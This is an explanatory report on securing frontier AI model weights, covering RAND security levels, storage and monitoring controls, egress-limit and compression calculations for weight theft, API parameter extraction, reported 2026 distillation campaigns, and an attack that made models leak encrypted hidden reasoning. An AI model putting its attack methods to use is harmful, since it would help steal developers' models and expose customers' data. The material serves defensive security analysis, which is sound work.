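The newsletter post *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes frontier companies as broadly equivalent to SL3. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, put most of them at SL2 to SL3. The Financial Times report of December 2026 placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 and, according to Daily Sabah, relied on two people familiar with the matter.

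Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security. She said they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what a company would need to defend against China.

| Source | Finding | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Priority measures not widely in place | Outside assessment |
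| Anthropic, 2025 | Its own ASL-3 standard is in force | Self-report |
| *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* | SL2 to SL3 for most developers | Outside estimate |
| *Closing the AI Security Gap*, 2026 | Broadly SL3 across frontier companies | Outside estimate |
| Financial Times, December 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 | Unpublished assessments, described by unnamed people |
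| Rosen, December 2026 | Neither company fully at SL3 | Outside estimate by a named expert |

None of these is a published audit. The estimates roughly agree, but the people making them may have talked to the same insiders or read one another, so the six sources can't be counted as independent measurements. "Just below SL3" could also describe anything from a company with a few old servers left to fix to one where hundreds of employees can still copy the weights.

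Less is known about the other developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. Those grades cover safety as a whole, so a company could do badly on them while guarding its weights well.

On the available evidence, the best-known developers can probably stop most criminals but are still exposed to some insiders and to capable states. In its 2025 document, Google DeepMind recommended SL4 for a model that could automate AI research. No public estimate suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic could reach that level soon.

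### Whether higher levels are worth the cost

Security specialists often complain that lists of controls encourage box-ticking. In one of many examples, LiteLLM's release system required two approvals, but one attacker supplied both using two stolen tokens. An auditor who checked only that the rule existed would have passed the system.

The levels include testing as well as settings. From SL3, RAND expects an elite, well-funded outside team with access to the company's designs and code to try to break in. From SL4, the company also has to try to steal its own weights. These tests can expose controls that exist only on paper. A longer checklist can't supply leadership, which RAND named as one of four elements essential to a successful regime in a separate study of how nuclear, chemical and health care regulators get companies to follow security standards.

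The security levels rest on expert opinion. Nobody has compared companies at SL2 and SL3 to see whether the latter have fewer models stolen, and there are too few frontier developers to do so properly. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3, but they disagreed completely about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a highest-priority operation by a top state. A company deciding whether to spend billions on SL5 has little beyond judgement to choose between these views.

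The lists also go out of date. RAND defines a level by the attackers it should stop, so SL3 requires more measures as criminals get better tools. AI agents already let people carry out attacks they could not have written in 2024. A company that completed the 2024 list and then changed nothing could fall below SL3. RAND's 2026 controls will also need revision.

Security does slow research, at least at the upper levels. Rosen expects that isolating systems, tightening supply chains and limiting employees' access could delay new models. RAND's experts were most divided over the SL4 and SL5 measures that would most reduce productivity and collaboration. At SL5, for instance, a company should not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a fault in a live product.

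Good design and early preparation can reduce the burden of SL5. The SL5 draft lets AI systems run experiments in confined environments outside the enclaves, where the code doesn't need full human review. A developer can also build the right kind of data centre now and adopt the daily restrictions only when its models justify them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* suggests that companies may act too late, forecasting that on the present course AI will be able to automate AI research before any developer reaches SL5.

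Spending heavily to protect a model's weights may also seem pointless if anyone can download a similar open-weight model a few months later. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. The case for security would be weaker still if it slowed research. A developer whose research slowed by 10% would lose about 1.2 months of progress a year, nearly a third of a four-month lead.

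Still, a four-month lag in overall ability doesn't mean that open models gain every dangerous ability four months later. An open model might match a closed one at writing code and remain well behind it in biology. Four months can also be valuable, for example if defenders use the time to find and fix the flaws that a new model is good at exploiting. And the case for SL5 mostly concerns a model that a company keeps for its own research, whose abilities may never appear in a public product for others to match. If such a model speeds up work on its successors, a thief who gets it early gains more than four months.

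The estimate is a better argument against protecting every model equally. Once a comparable open model is available, the old weights are worth much less to a thief, and the developer could move secure hardware and staff to its newest model. It would have to do this carefully, because old weights can still contain private data and clues to the developer's methods.

Few people in this debate believe that a company alone can resist one of the most capable states. RAND said in 2024 that SL5 would probably need help from the national security community. Rosen wants the US government to give developers classified threat assessments and specialised expertise, while Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Some of RAND's team have proposed a national sprint towards SL5 in an essay for the Institute for Progress,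 an American think tank.

Government help also has risks, as the forum post acknowledges. An agency that vets a company's staff and designs its networks gains considerable influence over the company. RAND also notes that its analysis assumes a foreign thief, and that weights are much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services break into domestic companies.

SL4 still has value for a company acting alone, because a state would have to use one of its few top-priority operations to steal the weights, perhaps instead of targeting a rival's weapons programme. Criminal gangs can steal weights from a developer below SL3.

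## Controls on storing, using and moving weights

A developer that wants to reach SL3 has to start by finding every copy of its weights. A three-month training run that saves the weights every three hours produces about 720 checkpoints, and researchers may then copy some to other machines.

### An inventory and a restricted store

An inventory lists the location, owner, purpose and deletion date of each copy of the weights. To check it, the security team searches the company's storage for copies missing from the list. Searching by hash finds exact duplicates but misses compressed or fine-tuned copies. Searching for very large unregistered files finds more of the altered copies, but also finds harmless datasets that someone has to rule out.

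A restricted store limits the number of copies of the weights. In RAND's design for SL3, the weights stay in a few centrally managed places, perhaps one each for training, research and the live service, and researchers cannot make another copy themselves. The developer does not run less secure software on those machines or share them with other companies, although cloud customers often share machines.

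The store protects only the weights kept in it. A copy held by a customer or testing partner needs equivalent protection, as the LLaMA and Mistral leaks showed. RAND also notes that a store cannot hold all the methods behind the model.

Using the store makes researchers wait. The manager who wanted to keep a checkpoint on a test machine did so because the store was full, and a developer that buys too little space will get more requests like hers. An outage also interrupts the work of everyone who depends on the store, so the developer needs a backup, which is another copy to protect.

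### Encryption and keys

Encryption makes a stolen file useless to anyone without the key. RAND expects 256-bit encryption at security levels above its most basic one, and no known computer could guess a key of that length. Thieves therefore go after the key. It takes up only 32 bytes, so a dishonest employee could write it on a sticky note. Limits on outgoing data can delay the theft of a terabyte for weeks, but they can't stop someone from carrying out a handwritten key.

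Companies keep encryption keys in a separate system from the weights, with different administrators, so that one stolen login does not give access to both. Some use a hardware security module (HSM), a device that encrypts and decrypts data internally and never gives out the key. Using a different key for each checkpoint limits what a thief can decrypt with one stolen key. Replacing a key does not protect a file that a thief has already copied, unless the company destroys every copy of the old key before the thief gets one.

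For SL5, RAND rules out any way of recovering a lost key. This prevents emergency access, but a company that lost the key would also lose the model.

Encryption works well for weights in storage or in transit. But ordinary chips can compute only with decrypted weights, so an intruder who controls a running server can read them.

### Using weights without reading them

A narrow software interface lets staff perform a short list of permitted operations without direct access to the weights. For the live service, the interface can accept only text and return only the model's output. Fine-tuning requires more operations. In RAND's suggested version, a researcher sends in examples, receives the results from the model's last layer, and sends back a calculation of how those results should change. This lets her train the model without opening the weights file.

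As well as blocking the command that copies a file, the security team has to check every permitted operation for ways to rebuild the weights. RAND gives the example of a seemingly harmless function that returns one chosen weight. Someone could call it for every weight in the model. RAND also warns against letting researchers freely choose how the system scores a model's errors, because an engineer could work out the weights from the scores.

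These interfaces suit routine work better than new research. A researcher who studies a model's internal workings may need thousands of its internal values, in combinations the interface's designers did not expect. The company can run her code inside the store and, after a review, release only the results. But if each review takes two days and she revises her code five times, she loses two working weeks. If there are too few reviewers, researchers will press for direct access again.

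### Approval by more than one person

Multiparty authorisation requires a second person to approve a sensitive action, such as exporting a checkpoint or adding an operation to the interface. It works best with a short access list. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance each year of taking over any given employee's account, independently of the others. If 30 people can each export weights alone, the chance that the attacker gets at least one of their accounts is about 45%. With five people, it is about 10%. If an export needs any two of the five, the chance that the attacker gets at least two accounts is about 0.4%.

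The true chance would be higher because one break-in can expose several accounts, as it did at LiteLLM. Requiring each approver to use their own physical security key helps, as does choosing approvers from different teams.

Approvers also stop reading requests carefully when too many arrive. Reviewing 60 a day at five minutes each takes five hours. A company can keep the number down by requiring approval for exports and permission changes, but not for ordinary work through the interface. It also needs a second approver on call so that urgent repairs at night don't have to wait.

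### Monitoring for unusual behaviour

Monitoring software records who reads the weights, from which machine and how much, and alerts an analyst when the pattern changes. RAND recommends keeping these logs in a system that accepts new entries but does not let anyone edit old ones. It also recommends honeypots, which are decoys that no legitimate job needs to open. A fake checkpoint makes a good honeypot because almost any attempt to open it should be investigated.

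Monitoring for theft assumes that a theft looks different from normal work. This is a fair assumption for servers that only answer customers. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that these servers do one job and their output has a predictable format. Even there, the computing load varies so much from minute to minute that it could hide an intruder's activity. Research clusters are harder to monitor because staff often move large files.

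A low error rate can still produce many false alarms. If jobs read weights 100,000 times a day and the monitoring software wrongly flags one read in 1,000, analysts must deal with 100 false alarms a day. They can make the software less sensitive, but then it is more likely to miss a thief who works slowly. An intruder with valid credentials may set off no alert at all, as happened at Uber.

### Limits on outgoing data

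An egress limit caps how much data can leave a system in a given time, which gives the defenders longer to notice a theft. The time needed to move the weights out is

*T* = *S* / (*c* × *b*)

where *S* is the size of the weights, *c* is the compression ratio (10 if the thief can shrink them tenfold) and *b* is the outbound rate. For a model of one terabyte:

| Outbound rate | No compression | Tenfold compression |
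|---|---|---|
| 0.1 megabytes a second | 116 days | 11.6 days |
| 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days | 1.2 days |
| 4 megabytes a second | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 100 megabytes a second | 2.8 hours | 17 minutes |

A busy service cannot set *b* very low, because it has to send answers to its customers. A million output tokens a second, at four bytes each, is four megabytes a second, which adds up to the size of the whole model every 2.9 days. A thief could not use all of that traffic, since customers would notice missing answers. Hiding the weights in a tenth of it would take 29 days, or 2.9 days if the weights were compressed tenfold.

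The limit is more useful when it applies to each group of machines separately. If 100 groups share those million tokens equally, each needs only 40 kilobytes a second, and moving one terabyte out through a single group would take 289 days even if the thief used the group's whole allowance. To go faster, the thief would have to break into more groups, which gives the defenders more chances to catch him.

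Developers can lower *b* further by compressing text before they send it. Images, voice and video need far more data, so Brown and colleagues suggest separating the servers that run the language model from those that assemble the final output, and limiting what passes between them.

An intruder who controls a server may be able to change a software limit on it, so RAND's stricter levels put the limit in hardware. A hardware limit still cannot stop someone from carrying out a disk. Staff sometimes need to move a whole model for good reasons, such as a move to a new data centre, and this requires a separate route with its own approvals.

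RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought they were ineffective and certain to disrupt legitimate work. Each side may be right about different systems, because a tight limit is workable for a training cluster that sends out very little data but not for a popular video service.

Checking the model's outputs can complement an egress limit. A separate system reruns a sample of requests and checks whether the model could plausibly have produced the answers that were sent out. This reduces the amount of data a thief can hide in the answers, but doesn't eliminate it, because the same model can give slightly different results on different chips.

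### How far a thief can compress the weights

Developers already compress models two- to fourfold to run them more cheaply. Those versions have to respond to customers immediately, whereas a thief can accept a file that needs a lot of repair before use. Brown and colleagues tested how much smaller such a file could be. They stored approximations of the weights, unpacked them, and then trained the model further to recover lost performance.

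One model of weight theft assumes that an intruder already controls the servers that answer customers and hides pieces of the weights in replies to accounts the intruder has created. The number of days needed to extract the weights, *T*, depends on their compressed size, the number of accounts, how much data each account receives and the share of that data that can carry hidden information. If the defenders have a fixed chance *p* of catching the intruder each day, the theft succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*T*</sup>.

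The paper's example is a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, or 3.6 terabytes, roughly the size the team assumes for GPT-4. The thief has 200,000 accounts, can hide data in a tenth of what those accounts receive, and faces a 0.1% chance of detection each day. If the service sends only text, the theft would take 6,000 days and have about a 0.25% chance of success. Compressing the weights 32-fold would cut the time to 188 days and raise the chance of success to 83%. If each account also receives one image a day, the theft would take 118 days without compression and less than four with it.

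These figures favour the thief, because the paper treats 200,000 accounts and a tenth of the data as upper limits. It also keeps the daily chance of detection fixed, although sending more data should make the thief easier to notice. If better monitoring raised that chance to 1% a day, the 188-day theft would succeed only about 15% of the time.

Brown and colleagues tested two small open-weight models from Alibaba on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

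| Model | Approximate compression | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | None | 56.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8-fold | 55.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 14-fold | 54.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 28-fold | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | None | 70.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 5-fold | 65.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 7-fold | 61.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 11-fold | 48.5% |

The paper describes the 14-fold result as 16-fold compression without loss of performance. That is generous, because although the exam score fell by only 1.6 points, the model became clearly worse at predicting ordinary web text, with perplexity about 50% higher. The repair used only one billion tokens, about 0.01% of what Alibaba had used to train the model.

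The larger model lost 22 points at 11-fold compression. Brown and colleagues gave it only 50 million tokens of repair training, so more training might have recovered some of the loss. They still think larger models may be easier to compress, because their compressed weights matched the originals more closely. The highest figure, 160-fold for Meta's Llama-3-70B, rests on that comparison alone, and they did not test how well the model worked afterwards. A defender could reasonably plan for tenfold compression and treat 100-fold as possible, though nobody has demonstrated it on a working frontier model.

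The team also tried three defences. Training a model to resist compression made its weights only 3–10% harder to compress. Another defence was to rearrange the weights regularly so that pieces stolen on different days would not fit together. A thief can weaken this defence by converting the pieces into a standard form, but would still find it hard to rebuild the whole model that way.

The most promising defence was a watermark hidden in the weights, recording when and where the copy was in use. It took a tenth of a second to compute and survived further training. Brown and colleagues did not test it against deliberate removal, and heavy compression might damage it too. Investigators could use a watermark to identify which data centre stolen weights came from, but it cannot prevent the theft.

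### Confidential computing

Confidential computing protects weights during use by running the model in a part of the hardware that the rest of the machine, including its administrators, cannot read. The developer releases the decryption key only to a machine that can prove what it is running:

1. The chip maker builds a secret key into each chip. This key is the hardware root of trust.
2. When the machine starts, the hardware records hashes of the software it loads.
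3. The chip signs those hashes with its secret key. Engineers call the signed statement an attestation.
4. The developer's key server checks the signature and compares the hashes with a list of approved software.
5. If everything matches, the server sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected environment can read.

An attestation shows which software is running but not whether that software is safe. An approved program with a flaw will pass the check and may then leak the weights. Anyone who can add a program to the approved list can also get the key, so it is a good idea to require a second person to approve changes to the list.

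RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly in 2024 that confidential computing was the next step for protecting weights, although it was not ready for live services. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft is now working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring it into live services. Most of this work covers finished models and leaves out training systems, whose checkpoints are just as sensitive.

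Confidential computing also slows the model down. Citing two earlier studies, Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) put the extra delay at roughly 10–20% in *CloakLM*, so an answer that took five seconds might take six. They were proposing a faster alternative, so they had some reason to stress the delay. Day-to-day operation may be the bigger problem. Gekker and colleagues point out that engineers lack monitoring tools that work inside the protected environment, and that incident responders may not be able to inspect it. Chip makers also have no common format for attestations, so a developer with several kinds of chip has to check each kind differently.

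In current products, the hardware controls who can read an AI chip's main memory but does not encrypt the contents. Jain and colleagues warn that someone with physical access to the chip might therefore recover the weights. The protection also extends only as far as the chip maker's own high-speed connections, so a model spread across several racks may send data over an ordinary, unprotected network. One unprotected machine is enough to defeat the protection.

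In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail. They used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD server processors, then used the keys to forge attestations, which also undermined the protection on NVIDIA's AI chips. The attack requires physical access to the server, so a developer that relies on confidential computing still needs locked doors and trustworthy guards.

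### Scrambled memory and sealed hardware

CloakLM is software that makes a stolen copy of a chip's memory hard to use. Programs that run models usually store the weights in continuous blocks, in a predictable order, so a thief who has the raw memory can work out which part is which. CloakLM scatters the blocks, changes the order in which the layers load, and fills spare capacity on the connection to the AI chip with harmless traffic. The model still works because the software on the server keeps track of where everything is.

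Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. The models took 9 to 36 seconds longer to load but showed no measurable slowdown once running. Without CloakLM, the team rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of a model from copied memory in about eight hours. With it, they could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in that time. The extra traffic also increased the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to just over eight minutes, but most response teams would still take longer than that to respond.

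CloakLM assumes that the server running the model is secure. An intruder who controls that server can look up where the blocks are, so the software does not protect against the thief Brown and colleagues describe. The team also tested it only against existing attacks, one of them in simulation. A thief who knew about CloakLM might find a better way to sort the blocks.

In another 2026 proposal, Gekker and colleagues describe a secure weight module, a dedicated, sealed device that would store the weights and run the model inside. It would have no operating system and would allow only the operations needed to answer requests, much as an HSM uses a key without revealing it. Today's confidential computing relies on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them could expose the weights. A simpler device would have fewer weaknesses for attackers to exploit, and engineers might be able to prove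 mathematically that its most important protections hold.

Building a sealed module is much harder than building an HSM, because it would need to contain something close to a full AI chip. Leading firms estimate that developing casing that resists physical attack by the most capable states would take 18 months to four years. Gekker and colleagues expect the complete module to take several years, and suggest that it should reduce the model's performance by less than 10%. Even a perfect module would have to output answers, which somebody could use to train an imitation of the model.

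### Physical isolation

A developer can also keep weights on machines with no outside connection. RAND's measures for SL3 already include two locked doors or guard posts between any public area and the machines, frequent sweeps for intruders and monthly sweeps for hidden devices. At SL5, the transfer rules should prevent even authorised staff from taking large amounts of data out of the room.

Isolation removes the thief's easiest route, but new parts and software updates still have to come in, and people go in and out every day. It also restricts researchers more than any other control. They cannot download a program, look something up online from the same machine or work from home, and they must wait for someone to check any results they want to take out.

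RAND exempts models in live use from complete isolation because they have to answer requests from the internet. Isolation suits backups, unfinished models and models that a company keeps for its own research.

### Which controls to add first

Besides fewer copies, fewer people with access and programmes against malicious insiders, RAND's seven priorities for 2024 included interfaces that resist copying, confidential computing, outside testing and several layers of defence. RAND did not rank them. Sorting the technical controls by how much they help, and how much they delay research, gives roughly this order:

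| Order | Control | Main benefit | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inventory, restricted store, short access list, separate keys | Removes forgotten copies and easy targets | Some waiting for space |
| 2 | Two-person approval for exports | One stolen account is no longer enough | Minutes or hours for each export |
| 3 | Narrow interfaces | Most staff, and anyone who steals their logins, cannot read the weights | Days when research needs a new operation |
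| 4 | Monitoring and egress limits | More time and more chances to catch a thief | Small for text services, larger where staff move big files |
| 5 | Confidential computing | Protects weights while a model runs | Slower answers and harder repairs |
| 6 | Complete isolation | Removes the network route | Severe for daily research |

CloakLM could be a cheap addition for a developer that rents machines in someone else's data centre, once other researchers have tested it. Secure weight modules can't be placed in the order of controls yet because nobody has built one.

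The order of these controls is a judgement, because RAND's experts agreed more about which measures to include than about which provide the most protection. The store comes first because other controls depend on it. For example, an egress limit on the main store does not protect a checkpoint on a test machine with its own internet connection.

RAND generally advises developers to finish one security level before paying for the next, but to start early on anything that takes years, such as an isolated building.

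## Copying a model through its public interface

Encryption, egress limits and isolated buildings protect the weights file, but they do not stop a paying customer from sending the model a million questions and keeping the answers. Large customers usually send questions through an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets their software use a model running on the developer's machines.

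Parameter extraction means calculating some of a model's weights from its answers. The result is exact, but researchers have recovered only a small part of the weights of commercial models this way. Distillation means training another model on the answers so that it picks up the same abilities. It can reproduce much of what the original model does, but it doesn't reveal any of the original's weights, and whoever does it still needs a decent model to start from and the chips and engineers to train it.

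### Recovering one layer

A language model chooses its next token by giving every token in its vocabulary a score. The last layer calculates the scores from a shorter list of internal numbers:

*z* = *Wg*

where *g* is the list of *h* internal numbers, *W* is the last layer's weights and *z* is the list of scores. In the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, *h* is 8,192 and there are 32,000 scores. Because 8,192 numbers determine all 32,000 scores, the scores can't vary freely. Once someone has collected the scores for 8,192 varied prompts, the scores for any further prompt are just a weighted sum of the earlier ones. The point at which this starts to happen reveals *h*, the model's width. The same algebra recovers *W*, except for an unknown *h* × *h* matrix that scrambles its columns.

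Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tried this on five OpenAI models with the company's permission. OpenAI's API did not show every token's score, but customers could see the probabilities of the most likely tokens and adjust the odds of tokens they chose. The team used those two features to work out the remaining scores. For less than $20, they recovered the whole last layer of two older models, ada and babbage. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they recovered only the layer's width, for $200 and $800, and OpenAI confirmed the results. They estimated that recovering the full layer would have cost $2,000 to $8,000, but they did not do so, in order to protect the weights.

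The one layer that a thief can copy very cheaply is a small part of the model. In the LLaMA example, it holds about 262 million numbers, or 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the layer they extracted. They also saw no obvious way to reach the layers behind it, because those layers' calculations are not simple multiplications.

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after the team warned them. The simplest repair would be to remove the option to adjust the odds, but some customers use it to keep answers in a fixed format. Blocking requests that both use this option and ask for probabilities keeps each feature available separately and makes the attack about ten times as expensive. The attack would still be possible because the team also found slower methods that need no probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues discovered the same flaw independently,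 so keeping it secret would not have protected anyone for long.

### The campaigns reported in 2026

Distillation doesn't require a flaw in the API, and developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes four uses for another company's model: writing new training examples, showing its reasoning step by step, cleaning up existing data, and grading the answers of the model being trained.

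Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all reported unauthorised campaigns to copy their models in February 2026. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its model's reasoning but did not say who was behind it.

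The most detailed account was Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The company counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed them to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the three companies had allegedly used resellers.

No single prompt would have looked suspicious. In a typical one, the user asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Anthropic noticed variations of such prompts arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The accounts it linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent synchronized requests. To attribute the traffic, Anthropic compared IP addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected the MiniMax campaign while it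 was still running, and when Anthropic released a new model, the operators moved nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours.

By September the numbers were much larger. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives totals from a later report in which Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of secretly using Claude.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
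|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | 3.4 million, June and July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Named again |

Some of the growth may reflect better detection. The methods had also changed, with Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passing their customers' requests to Claude and returning its answers as their own. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that these conversations sometimes included sensitive information, so the people harmed may include customers who never chose to use Claude.

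The NSA, CISA and FBI went further that month in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accused six companies of distillation and called it the core of the companies' development strategy, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. Parts of the advisory look careless. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out.

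The accused companies have said little and did not immediately respond to Shepard (2026), in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the advisory a "deliberate attack" on China's progress in AI. In July, Moonshot had denied making its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Anthropic has described its evidence but not published the logs. It also has an interest in the conclusion, because it supports chip export controls and argues that distillation strengthens the case for them.

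### How much ability was copied

Nobody outside the accused companies knows how much their models gained from copying. CNAS says a proper test would require training the same model twice, with and without the copied data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models is also inconclusive. Chinese models are closer to American ones at coding than at abstract puzzles, but this could result from distillation or from companies concentrating on what sells.

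Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that Anthropic's 16 million exchanges amounted to 150–400 billion tokens. CNAS compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1, and concludes that even a third of the total would be larger "by orders of magnitude", though by its own figures a third would be about eight to 21 times as large. DeepSeek's share was only 150,000 exchanges, or perhaps 1.4–3.8 billion tokens, which is less than the R1 dataset.

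An August 2026 study by researchers from Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute and elsewhere tested open-weight models for traces of copying. The researchers gave the models the first few words of hidden reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Kimi K3's continuations in particular were strikingly similar to the original reasoning. A DeepSeek model did not show this similarity to Claude. The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?* quotes the researchers' caution that the work "cannot causally establish distillation".

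OpenAI ran a controlled experiment to measure how much hidden reasoning adds to what any customer can see. It trained two copies of one student model on a stronger model's programming and security work, showing one copy the exact reasoning and the other only summaries. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the copy shown the exact reasoning usually did better after initial training. After further training, it stayed ahead only with the largest computing budget tested, and the copy shown summaries did better with less computing power. OpenAI concludes that hiding the reasoning can limit the spread of hacking ability. That seems fair, but the mixed result suggests that a patient copier can still learn a lot from ordinary answers.

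### The flaw in hidden reasoning

Reasoning traces make good training data because they include the wrong turns and corrections that a final answer omits. Developers therefore show customers at most a summary. To avoid storing the full trace, they send it encrypted to the customer's computer, and the customer's software returns it with the next request.

The August study found that a company's weaker model would sometimes decrypt and repeat its stronger model's reasoning. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were all vulnerable, and all made repairs. That month the security company Xint found that OpenAI's repairs had missed a feature that compresses long conversations, and that outsiders could still use it to recover the reasoning. OpenAI fixed this on 23 October and paid Xint $6,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*. Xint inferred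 that the flaw could allow large-scale copying, but did not report training a model on what it recovered.

OpenAI saw 16,000 extraction requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI placed people associated with Moonshot at the centre of the effort. OpenAI did not say how many requests worked. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* raises the possibility that the campaign helped to train Kimi K3. But Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, so only the low-volume activity earlier that month could have contributed.

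In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reported that its automated attackers recovered reasoning from an earlier request 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra's original safeguards and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra's. At those rates, 16,000 attempts would yield about 8,600 traces with the original safeguards and about 32 with GPT-6.2 Astra's. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and Xint's discovery shows how easily a tester can overlook an attack route.

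### What the defences cost honest customers

Hiding the reasoning also keeps it from honest customers. A company investigating why its AI assistant sent a strange email can't read the assistant's full reasoning, and researchers who study how models think lose their best material.

Verifying customers' identities makes fake accounts more expensive, but a reseller with genuine documents will still pass. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which fraudsters exploited most. These customers are also the least likely to have a purchasing department to handle the paperwork.

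Rate limits cap how much each account can use. At its peak, the campaign attributed to Alibaba sent nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of up to about 860 each. With a limit of 100 a day, the operators would have needed about 30,000 accounts to sustain that volume. This would have made the campaign harder but probably wouldn't have stopped it, because Anthropic found a single reseller network with more than 20,000 accounts. A legitimate programmer using a coding agent could reach the same limit in a morning.

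Account clustering is more promising. The provider looks for accounts that share payment details, timing, addresses or prompts, then acts against the whole group. OKdiario reports that OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week. But a university class can look like a cluster, since its students may sign up in the same week, on the same network, and paste in the same assignment.

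False alarms on a research cluster waste analysts' time, but on a public interface they affect customers. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which distillers run 20,000. A detector that catches 95% of the distillers' accounts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest will flag 19,000 distillers' accounts and about 50,000 legitimate ones. Requiring several independent signals before acting would affect fewer legitimate customers but miss more distillers.

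The harm from wrongly suspecting a customer of distillation depends on how the provider responds. The American agencies suggest that providers limit reasoning depth for suspected distillers or move them to weaker models without telling them, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Secrecy keeps the distiller from adapting. But one of the agencies' warning signs is heavy use around the clock, and a group like METR also uses a model this way when testing it. If the provider secretly gave such a group a weaker model, the group could publish wrong conclusions about a system that other people rely on. A suspended customer can at least appeal, so secret changes are hard to justify before the provider has confirmed the abuse.

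Researchers have also tried to make answers less useful for training while keeping them useful to readers. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) proposed choosing the model's words so that a copy trained on them learns less. In one test, the copy's accuracy fell from 62% to about 45%. The method sometimes put stray technical codes into school maths problems. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, conceded in a talk on the method that a copier could probably get around it.

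A provider can watermark its model's text while keeping the answers usable, by slightly favouring certain words in a secret pattern. A model trained on enough of that text may reproduce the pattern. The watermark can only provide evidence after the copying has happened, and rewriting the text weakens it. Zhipu allegedly "cleaned" Claude's reasoning before using it. The pattern could also end up in an innocent developer's model, because customers post AI-written text all over the web.

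Sharing indicators, such as suspicious addresses and payment details, helps because distillers spread their requests across several companies. OpenAI shared its July findings with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The biggest gap is in access through cloud providers. Amazon promises customers who use Claude through its service that it will not show their prompts or Claude's answers to Anthropic. Honest customers value that promise, but Anthropic may not see a distillation campaign there as a result.

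### Theft, breach of contract or competition

American lawmakers tend to describe copying a model through its public interface as theft. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill that treats unauthorised copying of a model's abilities by certain foreign entities as a threat to national security. CNAS similarly limits its definition of adversarial distillation to copying for foreign adversaries or companies under their control, so an American company could copy a rival's model in the same way and fall outside the definition.

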